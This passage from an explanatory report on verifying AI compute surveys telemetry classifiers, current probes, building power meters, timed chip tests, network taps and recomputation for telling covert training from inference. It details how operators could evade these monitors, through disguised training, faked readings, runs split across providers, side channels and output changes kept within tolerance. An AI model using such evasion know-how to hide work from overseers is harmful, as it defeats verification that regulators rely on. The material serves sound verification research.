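The classifier also worked on GPU models that weren't in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, for each model in turn. It made no errors on eight of the nine and scored above 99% on the B200. A verifier wouldn't need to train a new classifier for every new chip, provided that the training examples came from varied hardware. A classifier trained only on one consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. Many of the same programs ran on several GPU models, so the nine-model test is mainly evidence that the classifier works on new hardware, and weaker evidence that it works on unfamiliar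 software.

The tests were also small compared with a real data centre. The 1,404 runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each, whereas frontier training lasts for months. No experiment used more than one server with eight GPUs, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. All the chips came from NVIDIA, so the tests did not cover Google's or Amazon's own AI chips.

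Two gaps in the workloads matter more. The inference runs did not include serving many users at once, which is what the honest company in the earlier example does, so the study does not show how often the classifier would wrongly flag such a company. The list of training runs also has no category for reinforcement learning, in which a model typically generates many answers before each update. Much of such a run is inference, so it may be harder to recognise as training.

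### When the operator disguises the work

Earlier research had mostly classified workloads that nobody was trying to hide. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new ways to disguise AI training and then improved the classifier in response, which produced 20 families of disguise. To test the classifier on an unfamiliar family, they left that family out and trained the classifier on the others.

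| Kind of disguise | Families | Detection when unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one GPU, evader has not seen the classifier | 14 | 93.8% on average |
| Training on several GPUs | 4 | at least 99.6% |
| Evader has studied the previous classifier | 2 | 43% and 87% |

Across the 18 families that did not require access to the classifier, the average was 95.2%. Once the training examples included a disguise, the classifier detected it every time. A verifier would therefore do worst against a new disguise and much better after discovering it and adding it to the training examples.

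The averages somewhat overstate how hard the classifier is to evade, because they give every family equal weight, while a real cheat would look for the family that works best. The detection rate for one family fell to 59% even though the evader had no inside knowledge. Gargiulo and Kulp cite the study only as evidence that telemetry reliably detects language-model training when the operator is not trying to deceive anyone. Rahman and Tajdari go further and conclude that the defender has the advantage.

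The best support for this is the result for several GPUs, since training a frontier model takes more than one chip. Chips that train together have to exchange data, which leaves traces that an evader must also disguise. But none of the nine counters measures traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server, so the classifier can only have detected these exchanges through their effects on readings such as power and utilisation. Nobody has yet shown that the result holds for thousands of chips spread over many servers, although an evader would have more communication to hide at that scale.

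Rahman and Tajdari describe the hardest class as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. This may be right under domestic law, because a regulator can keep the latest version of its classifier secret. The scenario seems less exceptional under an international agreement, because a company or government would want to inspect any monitoring program before letting it run beside its most valuable models, and would learn much of what a thief would know. The lower detection rates may therefore be the relevant ones for a treaty.

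Disguising training also generally slows it down, which Rahman and Tajdari believe makes evasion uneconomic at frontier scale. But they have not yet established how large the slowdown would be for an evader who knows the classifier well, and they leave this for future work.

### How much a flag proves

A false-positive rate of 3.06% sounds low, but its meaning depends on how much training there is to find. Suppose a verifier checks 1,010 windows, of which 1,000 come from inference and 10 from training. The classifier flags about 31 of the inference windows (1,000 × 0.0306) and nearly all of the training windows (10 × 0.989, or about 10). The share of flags that are correct is

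10 ÷ (10 + 31) ≈ 24%

so about three flags in four are false. In the study itself, 97% of flags were correct, because most of the runs were training. If a data centre does no training at all, every flag is false.

Each chip produces 2,880 separate 30-second windows a day, about 88 of which would trigger a false flag. The 32,000 chips in the earlier example would produce 2.8 million false flags a day, far too many for inspectors to investigate each one.

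One remedy is to wait for more windows before acting. A chip produces 120 windows an hour. About 4 of them would be flagged if the chip were running ordinary inference, and about 119 if it were training openly. Even in the hardest class of disguise, where the detection rate is 43%, about 51 would be flagged. If each window were an independent test, a chip running inference would almost never get 51 flags by chance, so the verifier could easily tell inference from disguised training.

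But errors in successive windows are correlated, because a chip often runs the same program for hours, and a program that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. In the extreme case, all the false flags would come from about 3% of inference programs, which the classifier would flag in every window. Among 1,000 chips running inference and 10 secretly running training, 31 of the inference chips and all 10 of the training chips would then be flagged for the whole hour, so still only about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

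Comparing neighbouring chips doesn't necessarily help either. Hundreds of chips that serve the same model run the same software, so the classifier may make the same mistake on all of them. It can also keep missing the same disguised workload over time. The 43% is an average over three variants of a disguise, and if the classifier always misses one variant, a year of readings will not reveal it.

Repetition therefore removes random errors but not systematic ones. Correcting those requires new information. For example, an investigator could examine a suspicious program once, establish that it is inference and add it to the classifier's examples. This is feasible if a data centre runs a few large programs for months, but harder if its customers bring new ones every day.

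Even a correct training flag doesn't prove a violation, because most proposed rules allow fine-tuning and small training runs, and the classifier does not report a run's size. The verifier would have to combine the flags with the number of chips and the hours they ran. This would at least give an estimate of how many operations went into training, which a count of all operations does not.

### Looking more closely at a higher price

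More detailed measurements could reduce these errors. A GPU runs small programs called *kernels*, such as one that multiplies two large tables of numbers. NVIDIA's profiling tool, Nsight Compute, can measure individual kernels. According to its documentation, it inserts itself into the running application, detects each kernel as it starts and collects measurements from the GPU.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used this tool to check the size of a language model during inference. A customer who pays for a large model could use such a check to find out whether the provider has substituted a smaller one. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, tests claims that a model is at least or at most a certain size, on two consumer GPUs and an H100.

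Rahman and Tajdari report an added running time of 1,200% to 5,300%, so a job that normally takes one minute would take between 13 and 54 minutes. No operator could accept that slowdown all day, whereas the nine NVML counters add almost no overhead. This comparison covers only overhead, not accuracy, because the two methods are used to answer different questions.

Detailed profiling could still be useful for spot checks. Profiling a chip for one minute a day would take up less than 0.1% of its working time, and a verifier could reserve it for chips that the low-overhead classifier had repeatedly flagged. But the profiler has to run inside the customer's application, so it is more intrusive than counters the provider can read from outside.

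### Cloud providers as monitors

Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, which are well placed to run a classifier because their customers cannot change the readings. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers keep records for regulators, verify what large customers are doing and in some cases enforce the rules.

Providers already have much of the information needed to classify workloads. They record how many chips a customer rents and for how long, because they bill for it, and customers would find those records hard to falsify. They monitor power use and the traffic between servers to keep their equipment healthy. Some also record how hard each chip is working. Providers normally don't look at customers' code or data, and Heim and colleagues do not want classification to depend on their doing so.

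Their suggested process starts with the few hardware configurations that could efficiently train a frontier model. The provider collects examples of known workloads on each configuration and uses them to build a classifier. When a customer wants such a configuration, the provider checks the customer's identity and asks what the configuration will be used for. The provider then uses the classifier to test the answer, and staff follow up doubtful cases.

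Starting with the largest customers makes flags more reliable, because training is more common among them. If 200 of every 1,000 windows came from training, about 89% of flags would be correct instead of 24%. Asking customers to declare their training makes flags on undeclared workloads less reliable, because honest developers would declare theirs, leaving only a few hidden training runs among many inference workloads.

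Earlier classifiers had reached 95% accuracy at telling apart ten kinds of AI model in a public dataset from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be far too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They also pointed out that researchers had mostly generated the test data themselves, on few hardware configurations. Rahman and Tajdari used more varied hardware, but they too generated their own workloads, and their false-positive rate of 3.06% is not far below the 5% that worried Heim and colleagues.

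Providers and regulators would also want different thresholds for flagging a workload as training. A regulator looking for secret training would accept more false flags to miss less of it. Rahman and Tajdari expect a provider to demand a higher probability before it accuses a paying customer. A provider that chose its own threshold could meet a duty to monitor while flagging almost nobody. A provider that trains frontier models in its own data centres, as Google does, cannot independently check its own training.

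### Runs split between providers

Researchers call splitting a training run between cloud providers *compute structuring*, after the practice of breaking a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid a report. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that the risk will grow as developers learn to train across separate sites.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a developer splits a run of that size equally among four providers. Each provider sees only 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the regulator has to add up their reports. If one provider mistakes its share for inference, the reported total falls to 7.5 × 10^25 and the run appears legal. Even if each provider independently had a 95% chance of recognising its share as training, all four would do so only 81% of the time.

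*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) tries to avoid depending on such precise classification. Its method compares each job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potentially training. The paper deliberately sets the threshold for total operations low, suggesting 10^24 for a legal limit of 10^26, so that a developer would have to split a run at the legal limit into more than a hundred parts to keep each one below the threshold.

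Providers would then share their records with one another or with a central body, using customer identifiers instead of names. That body would add up jobs that the same customer ran in sequence, and parallel jobs that exchanged enough data to be parts of one workload. It would also check how fast the operations accumulated. Seferis and Fist consider the system successful if it forces a secret developer to take three years or more, because the rest of the field would have advanced by then.

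Seferis and Fist argue that fake activity can only add to the operations and bandwidth a job uses, so no disguise could bring a large training run below the thresholds. This is an advantage over a classifier that looks for patterns. But the thresholds measure size, and inference can be just as large. A company serving a popular model from thousands of connected chips could exceed all three, and the method would label its work as training. They accept many false alarms because only a few companies can afford frontier training and inspectors could visit each of them. A telemetry classifier could reduce the number of visits by helping to identify large inference jobs.

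The scheme also assumes that there are fewer than ten capable providers and that they will cooperate across borders. Seferis and Fist identify one technical case in which it would fail, when the parts of a run need to exchange almost no data.

### Protecting the readings and testing the classifier at scale

All the detection rates depend on genuine readings, which an operator that controls its own servers could fake. Rahman and Tajdari want the monitor to read the counters through a path that the operator cannot alter, and the chip to sign the readings with a nonce to prevent replays. They also want an attestation that the classifier is the agreed version, since an operator could otherwise install one that labels everything as inference.

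NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence does not protect its power and utilisation readings in this way. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores what a verifier could still learn if it trusted neither the server nor the GPU. Its measurements, based on computation and memory, give statistical signs that a GPU is busy without relying on the manufacturer's counters.

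Readings that have not been falsified appear to be accurate enough. Rahman and Tajdari compared one desktop GPU's reported power with readings from a meter at the wall socket. Across 13 undisguised workloads, each extra watt the chip reported corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall. Some disguises made the rest of the computer work harder, which only the wall meter registered.

Better data could be collected with existing hardware. Under a proposed "Open Compute Verification Observatory", publicly funded computing clusters would publish telemetry from their AI work, labeled with what each run was. Public projects that build open models have enough chips to produce realistic data and can publish the labels, whereas frontier companies probably wouldn't publish labels and independent researchers lack the chips. The suggested starting point is Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000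 NVIDIA GH200 chips, which researchers used to develop the open language model Apertus.

Such a collection could show whether the results from eight GPUs hold for thousands, and other researchers could test their own classifiers and disguises on it. It would be less useful for measuring how often classifiers wrongly flag commercial inference, unless some of the clusters also served large numbers of users. Because the plan relies on volunteers, it would mainly reveal the work of organisations that nobody suspects, and a company might cite its participation as a reason to refuse stricter checks. Operators could also falsify the telemetry, since it would come through ordinary software. The collection would therefore be suitable for improving classifiers, but not for checking whether a particular operator has kept an agreement.

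## Measurements that do not depend on the operator's software

An operator who controls the software that reads a chip's built-in counters can fake the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a better classifier does not help, because it never receives the real readings.

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring the chip from outside with its own sensor, or by sending the chip tasks and timing the answers. Sensor measurements have distinguished training from inference in the laboratory. Timed tasks have so far shown only how busy a chip is, but they work over a network and need no equipment in the building.

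### A current probe on the power cable

The current a chip draws rises and falls with the work it does. Gargiulo and Kulp measured this on one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, with a *Rogowski coil*, a loop that clamps around a cable and detects changes in the cable's current. They took about ten million readings a second, for five seconds at a time. Because the coil does not register a steady current, the readings show the pattern of the chip's power use but not its average level.

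The tests included 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training, ten times each, which gave 680 recordings. The three kinds of training were full fine-tuning, LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which changes only a small set of added parameters) and gradient accumulation (which adds up the gradients from several batches before each update). Another 250 recordings covered an idle chip and 24 workloads unrelated to AI, such as sorting, bringing the total to 930.

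A random forest of the kind Rahman and Tajdari used then sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. Of its 30 features, 22 describe how the signal's strength is spread across frequencies and eight describe how the signal changes over time. Gargiulo and Kulp tested it only on models that were not in its training data.

It classified 97% of the recordings correctly. More than half of them were training, so a program that always answered "training" would have scored 55%. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore also give a *macro F1* score, which counts all three classes equally. For each class,

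F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of recordings given a label that belong to that class, and recall is the share of recordings in a class that receive its label. The F1 score combines the two, and the macro F1 is its average over the three classes. The macro F1 was 0.955, where 1 would be perfect, so the classifier did well on more than just the most common class.

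A language model first reads the whole prompt at once (*prefill*) and then generates its answer one token at a time (*decode*). Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings covered only prefill. This made training and inference harder to tell apart, because prefill is the part of inference that most resembles training. But their results do not show how the classifier would treat decode, which takes up much of a chip's time when it serves customers.

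### Why the optimiser update is recognisable

Unlike inference, training includes a backward pass and an update of the parameters, called the *optimiser update*. During the forward and backward passes, the chip uses each number it fetches from memory in many multiplications, so its arithmetic circuits stay busy. During the update, it reads each parameter, changes it slightly and writes it back. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle.

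The current therefore fluctuates less during the update, and more of the remaining fluctuation is at low frequencies. A recording of training shows one of these quieter periods in every step. On three of the larger models, several batches and the update that followed took 1.1 to 1.2 seconds in total. The quieter period lasts only a fraction of that time, so a counter read once a second would easily miss it.

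The classifier needed far fewer than ten million readings a second. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%, and the macro F1 from 0.955 to 0.928. The lowest accuracy at any rate they tried was 92.1%. A sensor needs at least two readings per cycle to capture a fluctuation, so 38,000 readings a second can capture fluctuations of up to about 19,000 cycles a second. Almost all the signal from AI work lies below 20,000 cycles a second, and the phases of training differ most below 200 cycles a second.

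The lower rate makes large installations more practical. At two bytes each, readings from the 32,000 chips in the earlier example would total about 625 gigabytes a second at the full rate and about 2.4 gigabytes a second at the lower rate.

### When the operator hides the training

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise in turn, after giving it examples of only the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises and 48–88% for the one based on LoRA. Adding a rule that searches each recording for a single optimiser update raised the LoRA figure to at least 98%.

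By comparison, Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier averaged 92.2% across its 20 families of disguise when each was unfamiliar. The probe needed only five seconds of data, so these figures suggest that faster readings help. They do not prove that a probe is better, because the disguises and chips were different.

Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the extra rule for the disguise that had escaped the classifier, so the 98% is weak evidence of how well the method would detect a new disguise. They set the rule so that it caused no false alarms on their honest recordings, but it did cause some on recordings they had not used to set it. They describe their attacks as initial insights, not a full test against an adversary.

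However, the disguises reduced training speed by 28–69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. An operator that loses half its training speed has to use twice as many chips or train for twice as long, which gives the verifier more opportunities to notice the training.

### Comparing the current with declared work

A classifier trained on known disguises may miss a new one. Kimpson avoids this problem by testing whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared, instead of whether it is training. The verifier first records the current while the chip does each kind of declared work. A program called an *isolation forest* then learns what those recordings look like, without needing recordings of a chip training a model. It repeatedly divides the data at random and treats a recording that is quickly separated from the rest as unusual.

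Kimpson tried this on the same type of GPU and probe, with 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The program flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of hidden training. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 short episodes of training that Kimpson inserted into inference, usually within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

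One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a low rate for a single chip, but at that rate 32,000 chips would produce about 87,000 a day. The rate for a busy data centre is also uncertain, because the chip was idle for most of the test and generated tokens for only 28 minutes. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but that is too short a period to rule out a rate of about six an hour per chip.

An alarm is also weaker evidence than a classifier's flag. The program was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. The approach therefore suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything they run, but would be a poor fit for a cloud provider whose customers bring new programs every day.

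The method depends heavily on the original recordings. If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, the program will usually raise constant alarms whenever the chip does that work, and they will notice the mistake. It is harder to notice if the chip trains while the inspectors are recording, because the program can then learn to accept training and raise no alarm. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must witness the recordings and later test the monitor with work they know to be training.

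The recordings should also cover several days. When Kimpson used only a few minutes from one day, the program flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Keeping the recordings up to date could become a large task for an operator that serves many models, but Kimpson tested only one model, with 168 million parameters, and did not measure how the task grows.

### A meter for the whole building

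A verifier could measure the power use of the whole data centre instead of fitting a probe to every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a meter that takes as few as two readings a second. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then use less power while they exchange gradients. The building's power use therefore rises and falls about once a second, whereas chips running inference follow no such shared cycle.

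The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or warm up, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues instead use a method from sonar called Viterbi tracking. It measures the strength of every frequency in each short stretch of the recording, then finds the gradually changing sequence of frequencies that is strongest overall. When the operator did nothing to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective disguise they found, it detected at least 87% of runs over a day. In small-scale experiments, that disguise required 93–267% more computing power to train an equally good model.

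These detection rates come from simulated power data, since Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility. In the simulation, the training run that the meter has to find uses 90% of the AI chips' peak power, while the data centre that should not set off the alarm contains several small training runs. The results are therefore no evidence that a meter could find the run of 10^24 operations in the earlier example, which would occupy about 1% of the chips. Other machinery with a similar cycle could also set off the alarm.

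### Tests that the chip has to answer

Monfared and colleagues designed four tests for cases where the verifier trusts neither the server nor the chip. Each test targets a different part of the chip. The verifier sends the chip a problem that takes a known time to solve. If another program is using the chip, the answer should arrive late. Each problem contains a new random number, so the operator cannot prepare answers in advance.

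The *hash puzzle* is a form of proof of work, the method that secures Bitcoin. The chip has to find an input whose hash is below a target value, which it can do only by trial and error. If it makes *R* attempts a second and each has a probability *p* of success, the average time to a solution is

average time = 1 ÷ (R × p)

If another program takes half the chip's capacity, *R* halves and the average solution time doubles. Individual times vary widely, largely by chance, so Monfared and colleagues recommend averaging the times of at least 20 solutions. Each attempt also uses memory, which makes it harder to pass the puzzle to cheaper hardware.

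*Repeated squaring* removes the luck. The chip squares a number, squares the result and so on, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *N*. After *T* squarings, a starting number *g* has become

y = g^(2^T) mod N

Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot speed up the chain. No known shortcut works without the prime factors of *N*, which the operator does not have. The chip also returns a short proof that lets the verifier check *y* without repeating the squarings. Cryptographers call this construction a verifiable delay function. One chain would use very little of a GPU, so the test runs hundreds in parallel.

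*Matrix multiplication* tests the chip's tensor cores, the circuits that perform most of a language model's arithmetic. The chip multiplies two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, and returns the product *C*. The verifier picks a random column of numbers *r* and checks whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, allowing for rounding. For tables with 32,768 rows and columns, the check takes about 1/11,000 as many operations as the multiplication. A wrong answer passes one check at most half the time, and it passes five checks in a row at most about 3% of the time.

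The *memory test* checks whether a large block of random data is still in the chip's own memory. At unpredictable moments, the verifier asks for a result that requires the chip to read pieces from all over the block. If the operator has moved the block to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the data has to travel over a much slower connection.

Monfared and colleagues ran the tests on an H100 and a T4, an older and much smaller GPU, while the chips were also running language models.

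| Test | What it detects | Measured response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Use of processors and memory | On the T4, a larger model delayed answers more than a small one | Constant extra power and slower AI work |
| Repeated squaring | Use of the general-purpose cores | On the T4, steady times that shifted when models were running | Constant extra power and slower AI work |
| Matrix multiplication | Use of the tensor cores | On the H100, larger models caused longer delays | High power use |
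| Memory test | Use of the chip's memory | On the H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data had been moved | Little power or speed, but 60 gigabytes of memory |

The memory test occupies 60 gigabytes, which is three quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100. The remaining 20 gigabytes would hold a model of at most 10 billion parameters at two bytes each. A company serving large models could not give up that much memory on every chip. The test is better suited to chips that an operator says are idle, because keeping that memory occupied prevents most large workloads from running.

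None of the four tests has yet distinguished training from inference. All the language models in the experiments were running inference. Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for a suspicious delay and measured no error rates. A late answer shows that something else is using the chip. This would expose work on a chip declared idle, but if the company says the chip is serving customers, an honest operator's chip would also answer late.

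The verifier also has to know which chip produced the answer. Monfared and colleagues propose detecting a different type of chip by its small rounding errors, which vary between GPU models. However, two chips of the same model make the same errors, so the tests cannot rule out that an identical chip elsewhere produced the answer. They would be more useful alongside a complete register of chips.

### Installing, calibrating and guarding the equipment

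Timed tests require the operator to run the verifier's program and give up some computing capacity. The verifier also has to establish how long each type of chip normally takes to answer and allow for network delays. A current probe takes no capacity from the chip, but somebody has to install it inside the building. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the authority would probably need to be on site continuously. The example data centre would need 32,000 probes, one for each chip. Metering the whole building would require far fewer visits and much less equipment.

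The sensor also needs protection. An operator who could move the probe to another cable, or alter its signal on the way to the recorder, would have the same advantage as one who controls the chip's counters. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore call for tamper-resistant protection of the readings. This is easier than securing a GPU because a probe is simple enough for the verifier to build and inspect. Both sides would still have to agree on the seals and who may open them.

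Operators have reasons to want limits on the sensor too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's design and even its weights, so a company might reasonably fear that a probe installed for verification could be used for espionage. The parties could agree to a slower sensor, given the finding that 38,000 readings a second are nearly as good as ten million, but nobody has shown how much this would protect the operator.

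Calibration is the largest gap in the evidence for probes. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single H200, so their study cannot show whether the same classifier would work on another chip, even of the same model. They are encouraged that telemetry classifiers have worked on several types of GPU. However, when Kimpson applied two of their published classifiers to his own H200 recordings, the results conflicted. The classifier trained on disguised examples flagged every window of honest prefill as training. The one trained only on honest examples wrongly flagged 2.4% of those windows, but missed one of the hidden training runs entirely.

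Kimpson's equipment and model differed from theirs, which may explain part of the disagreement. But a verifier would face such differences in every data centre. It would probably have to calibrate the sensor and classifier for each installation, using the software that runs there, rather than rely on one classifier for each type of chip.

Power measurements are also a poor guide to how much computation took place, because the energy used per operation varies with the number format and the data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates from tests on NVIDIA A100 chips that, in the worst case, a power recording could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. Under the strictest conditions the paper considers, which include letting the verifier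 re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%.

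## Recording traffic and re-running a sample of the work

For their tightest limit on hidden work, Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the verifier could re-run the work the operator had declared. Re-running work, or *recomputation*, can also serve as a check on its own. If the declared model reproduces the recorded output from the recorded input, the operator's account of that piece of work is probably true. But the verifier also has to know that the records are complete, so it cannot let the operator decide what to record. The records can instead come from a *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a cable.

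### From declaration to comparison

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, sets out how the two parts fit together. For the company that says its chips only answer customers' requests, the steps would be:

1. The company declares which models, code and data its chips use.
2. Taps divide the traffic on the company's cables into pieces, compute a hash of each piece and send the hashes to the verifier with the time. The company stores the traffic itself.
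3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the company has to produce traffic that matches them.
4. A separate cluster of chips that both sides trust runs the declared model on the recorded inputs.
5. The cluster compares its outputs with the recorded ones and reports whether they agree.

A hash doesn't reveal the data behind it, so the verifier never sees the customers' requests. The company has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose, so it can't tailor them to the check.

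Checking answers to customers can help detect secret training, because a secretly trained model is of little use to the company unless the model, or something it produces, leaves the data centre. If the company used the new model to answer customers, its answers would not match those of the declared model. If it sent the new weights elsewhere, the taps would record traffic that no declared work explains. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* therefore treats verification as a prediction problem. The better a permitted computation predicts each output, the less information from undeclared work that output can carry.

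If the company declares fine-tuning, the cluster can check that too by re-running a short segment of the training between two saved versions of the model, as in Shavit's scheme.

### Where to put the taps

Network engineers distinguish "north-south" traffic, between a data centre and the outside world, from "east-west" traffic inside it. East-west traffic runs partly between chips and storage and partly between chips. Cankaya estimates the cost of tapping each kind of traffic as a share of the data centre's cost.

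| Place | What a tap records | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the outside | Requests, answers, commands and files | Work whose results stay inside | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Data read, models loaded, new versions saved | Work done between loading and saving | 0.3–0.5% |
| Links between servers | Gradients and other intermediate results | Traffic within a server or rack, and whatever falls outside the sample | 0.2–1.5% |

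The outside connection is cheap to tap because it carries text, which uses little bandwidth. Cankaya calculates that a unit of 256 chips generates about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token travels in a packet of about 250 bytes, most of it formatting, so the unit sends less than one gigabit per second, which an ordinary network card can handle. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of comparable taps to record trades.

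The links between such units can carry about 200,000 times as much, which is too much for anyone to store in full. Cankaya suggests fitting every link with an optical splitter, which diverts a little of the light in a fibre. A switch would then connect one randomly chosen link at a time to the recording equipment. This would capture perhaps 0.01% of the traffic, but the company couldn't know which part. Even a small piece of a gradient is distinctive enough to compare with the declared training.

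Splitters only work on optical fibre, and chips in the same rack often communicate over copper. A tap on a copper cable has to read the electrical signal and send it on again, which adds delay and probably needs the manufacturer's help. As manufacturers connect more chips with copper, splitters can copy less of the traffic. Similarly, Google can join more than 9,000 of its own AI chips in one group, and a whole frontier training run could take place inside such a group without sending traffic through a tap on the links between groups.

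A verifier using an outside tap therefore also needs to check how busy the chips were. If 32,000 chips can generate 64 million tokens a second and the records account for 40 million, the verifier has no explanation for three eighths of their capacity. An honest company would also have spare capacity at quiet times, so this check limits hidden work without ruling it out.

Encryption is a smaller obstacle in most data centres, because the company usually holds the keys and can hand them to the trusted cluster once a session is over. The exception is confidential computing, which hides the keys even from the company.

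This assumes that the chips have no other way to communicate. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) stresses that taps are effective only if they intercept all or almost all communication with the chips. A company could try to get around them with a hidden radio transmitter or signals on the power lines, so the building needs physical monitoring as well.

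### How many outputs to re-run

The verifier doesn't have to re-run everything. If it re-runs a randomly chosen share *s* of all outputs, and *k* of the outputs are false, its chance of catching at least one is

chance = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Each false output goes undetected with probability 1 − *s*, and the company avoids detection only if all *k* do. With *s* = 0.1% and *k* = 5,000, the chance of catching at least one is about 99.3%. With *k* = 100, it is under 10%.

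Even 0.1% of requests can be a large number to re-run. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that a data centre with 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so a verifier would have to re-run 17 million of them. It could instead re-run a fixed number, such as 3,000 a day. If 0.1% of all outputs were false, this would give it a 95% chance of finding at least one, however large the data centre was. But 0.1% of 17 billion is 17 million false outputs. If there were only 5,000, the chance of finding one with 3,000 re-runs would be less than 0.1%.

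Whether re-running a sample is enough depends on how many false outputs the company needs. Suppose it has secretly trained a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama and wants to send it out by replacing answers to customers with pieces of the model. The model takes up 810 gigabytes. A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of about 150,000 carries about 17 bits, so an answer of 8,000 tokens carries 17 kilobytes, and the company would need about 48 million false answers. Even if the verifier re-ran only one answer in a million, it would expect to find about 48 of them.

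Sampling is therefore very effective against crude cheating on this scale. But the formula holds only if a re-run always exposes a false output, which is much harder to ensure if the company alters its answers only slightly.

### Why honest re-runs differ

Running the same model twice on the same input can give two different answers, even when nobody has cheated. Chips round numbers after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. A chip that kept only three significant digits would round away each 0.4 in (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 and get 100, but it would get 101 for 100 + (0.4 + 0.4). Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of such operations for every token.

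The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip processes together, which changes constantly with customer demand. The resulting rounding differences are usually too small to matter. But when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input gave 80 different answers, although the software always picked the most likely token.

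The model gives each possible token a score. Most modern software normally adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total, so it doesn't always pick the most likely token. The random numbers come from a *seed*, a starting value that produces the same sequence each time. If the operator records the seed, the verifier can add the same random numbers, and only the rounding differences remain.

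The verifier can also feed the whole recorded answer into the model at once and calculate what the model would have chosen at each position, instead of generating the answer again one token at a time. This is typically three to five times faster, and one differing token doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

### Setting the tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues found that with a shared seed more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For the rest, they measure how far the recorded token was from being the verifier's choice:

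gap = verifier's highest total − verifier's total for the recorded token

Suppose the verifier calculates a total of 12.31 for "car" and 12.30 for "van", and the recorded word is "van". The gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily cause. If the total for "van" were 8.00, the gap would be 4.31, and the word almost certainly didn't come from the declared model.

To decide how large an average gap to accept, Karvonen and colleagues ran three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters in several honest setups, using two types of GPU and keeping each model on one chip or splitting it across four. They then changed one thing at a time to see whether the gaps grew beyond the honest range, allowing a false-alarm rate of 1%. With about 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detected a model compressed to four bits per parameter. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

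The tolerance has to be wider if the verifier and the operator use different equipment. The method detected every change that Karvonen and colleagues tried when both sides used the same chips and software. But when they accepted results from different GPUs for the 30-billion-parameter model, the standard version of the test missed two of the smallest changes, although other ways of combining the gaps recovered much of the loss. For the same model, one common software package differed from the others about as much as one of the deliberate changes did, and the researchers left that package out of the main analysis. An agreement would need rules on which equipment and software are acceptable.

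The experiments were also designed for a customer checking whether a provider is serving the promised model. They did not cover speculative decoding, a common technique that speeds up inference by having a small model draft tokens for a larger one to check. A test that needs thousands of tokens evaluates a batch of answers together, so it may miss one slightly altered answer in an otherwise unaltered batch.

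This makes sampling less effective. If a re-run recognises only half of the false outputs, the chance of catching at least one of 5,000 at a 0.1% sampling rate falls from 99.3% to about 92%. More re-runs can make up for that, unless the company keeps every change within the tolerance, in which case every re-run will pass.

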